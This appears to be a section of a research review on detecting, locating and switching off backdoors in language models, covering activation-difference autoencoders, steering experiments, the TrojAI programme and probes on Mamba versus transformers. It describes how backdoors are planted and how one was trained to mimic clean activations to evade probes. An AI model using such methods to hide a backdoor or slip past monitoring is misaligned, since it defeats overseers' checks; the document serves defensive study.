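### Comparing a suspect model with its base

A defender who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can directly examine what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder for this purpose. Diff-SAE learns features of the difference between the two models' activations on the same input, while a crosscoder learns features from both sets of activations together.

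Kumar planted a backdoor with a year as its trigger in a transformer of 360 million parameters, which then wrote database code with a security hole. The score for each feature was

F1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of active cases that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered cases in which the feature is active). At the main layer tested, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The crosscoder's highest score at any layer was 0.235.

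The highest possible F1 score in this test was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs, but 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 0.25. Even with perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Diff-SAE clearly beat this type of crosscoder, but because it got the maximum score, the test can't show how well it would detect the remaining triggered inputs.

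The conditions were also easy for the detector. Kumar poisoned 40 per cent of the training examples, having found lower rates insufficient for such a small model. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor would have no labels to rank the features by.

Other methods compare a model with its base. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes directions from the difference between the two models' parameters and monitors activations along them. It needs none of the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. They found that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but can help an auditor find hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Pure Mamba models have no separate feed-forward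 layers, so the neuron comparison would need to be adapted for them. Subtracting activations or parameters should work on any architecture.

All of these comparisons require a clean base model. They would miss a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, such as those Hu and colleagues planted, because both models would contain it.

### Detecting a trigger and switching off the backdoor

A feature may reveal a trigger without being a good target for removing the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* tested this on the Gaperon models, whose triggers switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers and on the residual stream. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from all three detected the triggers perfectly or almost perfectly.

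Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the behaviour. Switching off a selected group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one of them made the model continue 89% of prompts without the trigger in French. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but strengthening it produced French only 1% of the time. Switching off the selected attention features did not reduce the behaviour.

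For the German trigger, switching off residual-stream features could stop the model from changing to German, but strengthening them in that layer almost never made it write German without the trigger. The model had seen much less German than French in training, so one feature may not have been enough to produce German from an English prompt.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, as a defender who didn't know them would have to. Some features still detected the triggers well, but the researchers needed prompts containing the triggers to identify those features. They conclude that tracing how a trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

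In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering activations along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's probe study worked no better than steering them along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without damaging the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but users of a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

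Their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic used the direction to predict behaviour, not to change it. A direction can carry information about a backdoor without controlling it. Hewitt (2026) also showed, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, that a single steering vector could make a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. A direction with a clear meaning at one strength may therefore have an unexpected effect at another.

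### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in TrojAI

TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested detectors on models for image classification, object detection, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, and eventually on large language models. It concentrated on finished models rather than their training data. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

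Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has clean and poisoned reference models to compare. It is much less effective on large, complex architectures because the backdoor's traces are too small to stand out. It would presumably work poorly on a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.

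Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger, although it takes far more computation. But they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or a conversational situation.

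Detectors that worked in one domain often failed in another. The general technique might carry over, but teams had to do significant work to adapt it. This is evidence that a detector needs new testing on each new kind of model. It doesn't show whether recurrent networks are easier or harder to inspect than transformers, because moving from images to text changes the data and the task as well as the network.

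The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop without an attacker. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because the two often appear together in its training pictures. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a detector may find a real weakness and wrongly report it as planted.

### Whether laboratory backdoors resemble real ones

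Most of these detectors have only been tested on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found reasons why those may be easier or harder to find than an attacker's. They used ordinary fine-tuning to plant backdoors in six transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoored models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and their scores on a test of truthfulness changed by −7.5 to +10 points. A careful developer might reject such models before release, so a detector that works on them may not work on backdoors that would pass normal checks.

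The same side effects made the exact trigger harder to find. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of candidate tokens and found that many besides the planted trigger made some models comply with harmful requests. Two methods that optimised prompts to produce the harmful behaviour found general jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger. Another method, which measured how sharply each token disrupted the parameters involved in refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. A backdoor with fewer side effects would have fewer false triggers, so the real one might be easier to identify if the search reached it.

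These tests assumed that the defender knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a search without this knowledge would produce too many false positives, because models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish on request. Even with this knowledge, the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal could not be used as a detector, because it was too similar in clean and backdoored models.

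*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper on this benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. The benchmark includes a backdoored model that its creators trained to produce the same activations on poisoned examples as a clean model. An attacker who controls training could do the same to evade a probe, whatever the architecture, but someone who contributes only data has much less control over the activations.

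Qin, Hua and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to work out which situation triggers a known behaviour, using steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who needs a backdoor to survive later training may have to make it easier to detect. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors tend to survive clean fine-tuning better, and a stronger backdoor might also leave a clearer trace in the activations. Nobody in these studies tested whether the backdoors that survive are easier to detect. If they are, testing detectors immediately after poisoning could underestimate how well the detectors would work on the backdoors that remain after later training.

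### Whether one architecture is more transparent

None of these results shows that one architecture is more transparent than another. Paulo and colleagues made the only direct comparison of probes on trigger-like behaviour, and whether the probes worked better on Mamba or the transformer depended on the method and the task. The stronger results on actual backdoors come from transformers, but mainly because researchers have tested transformers more. None of these studies includes a comparable test of probes on backdoored mixture-of-experts or hybrid models.

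Architecture might still matter when a trigger appears early in a long prompt. A transformer can leave information about the trigger in the keys and values of the trigger's own tokens until it writes the answer, so a probe on a token in between may not detect it. A pure Mamba model carries information from earlier tokens in its hidden state, so a probe on that state could in principle detect the trigger at any point after it appears.

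That advantage may be hard to use. The state of Mamba-2.8b contains more than five million numbers (64 layers × 5,120 channels × 16), and a probe with that many inputs can easily fit accidental patterns in a small set of examples. Paulo and colleagues probed only the residual stream. *WriteSAE* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders for recurrent state, which might reduce the problem by splitting the state into fewer active features.

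The paired experiment suggested earlier for Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b could test this if the experimenter probed each model at several distances after the trigger. The probes should read the residual stream in both models, as well as Mamba's hidden state and Pythia's stored keys and values. Comparing only the residual streams could make the trigger seem hard to detect in Mamba even though it was present in the hidden state. The test should also use small amounts of poisoned data, because probes might detect a backdoor as prominent as those in Anthropic's experiment almost perfectly in both architectures.
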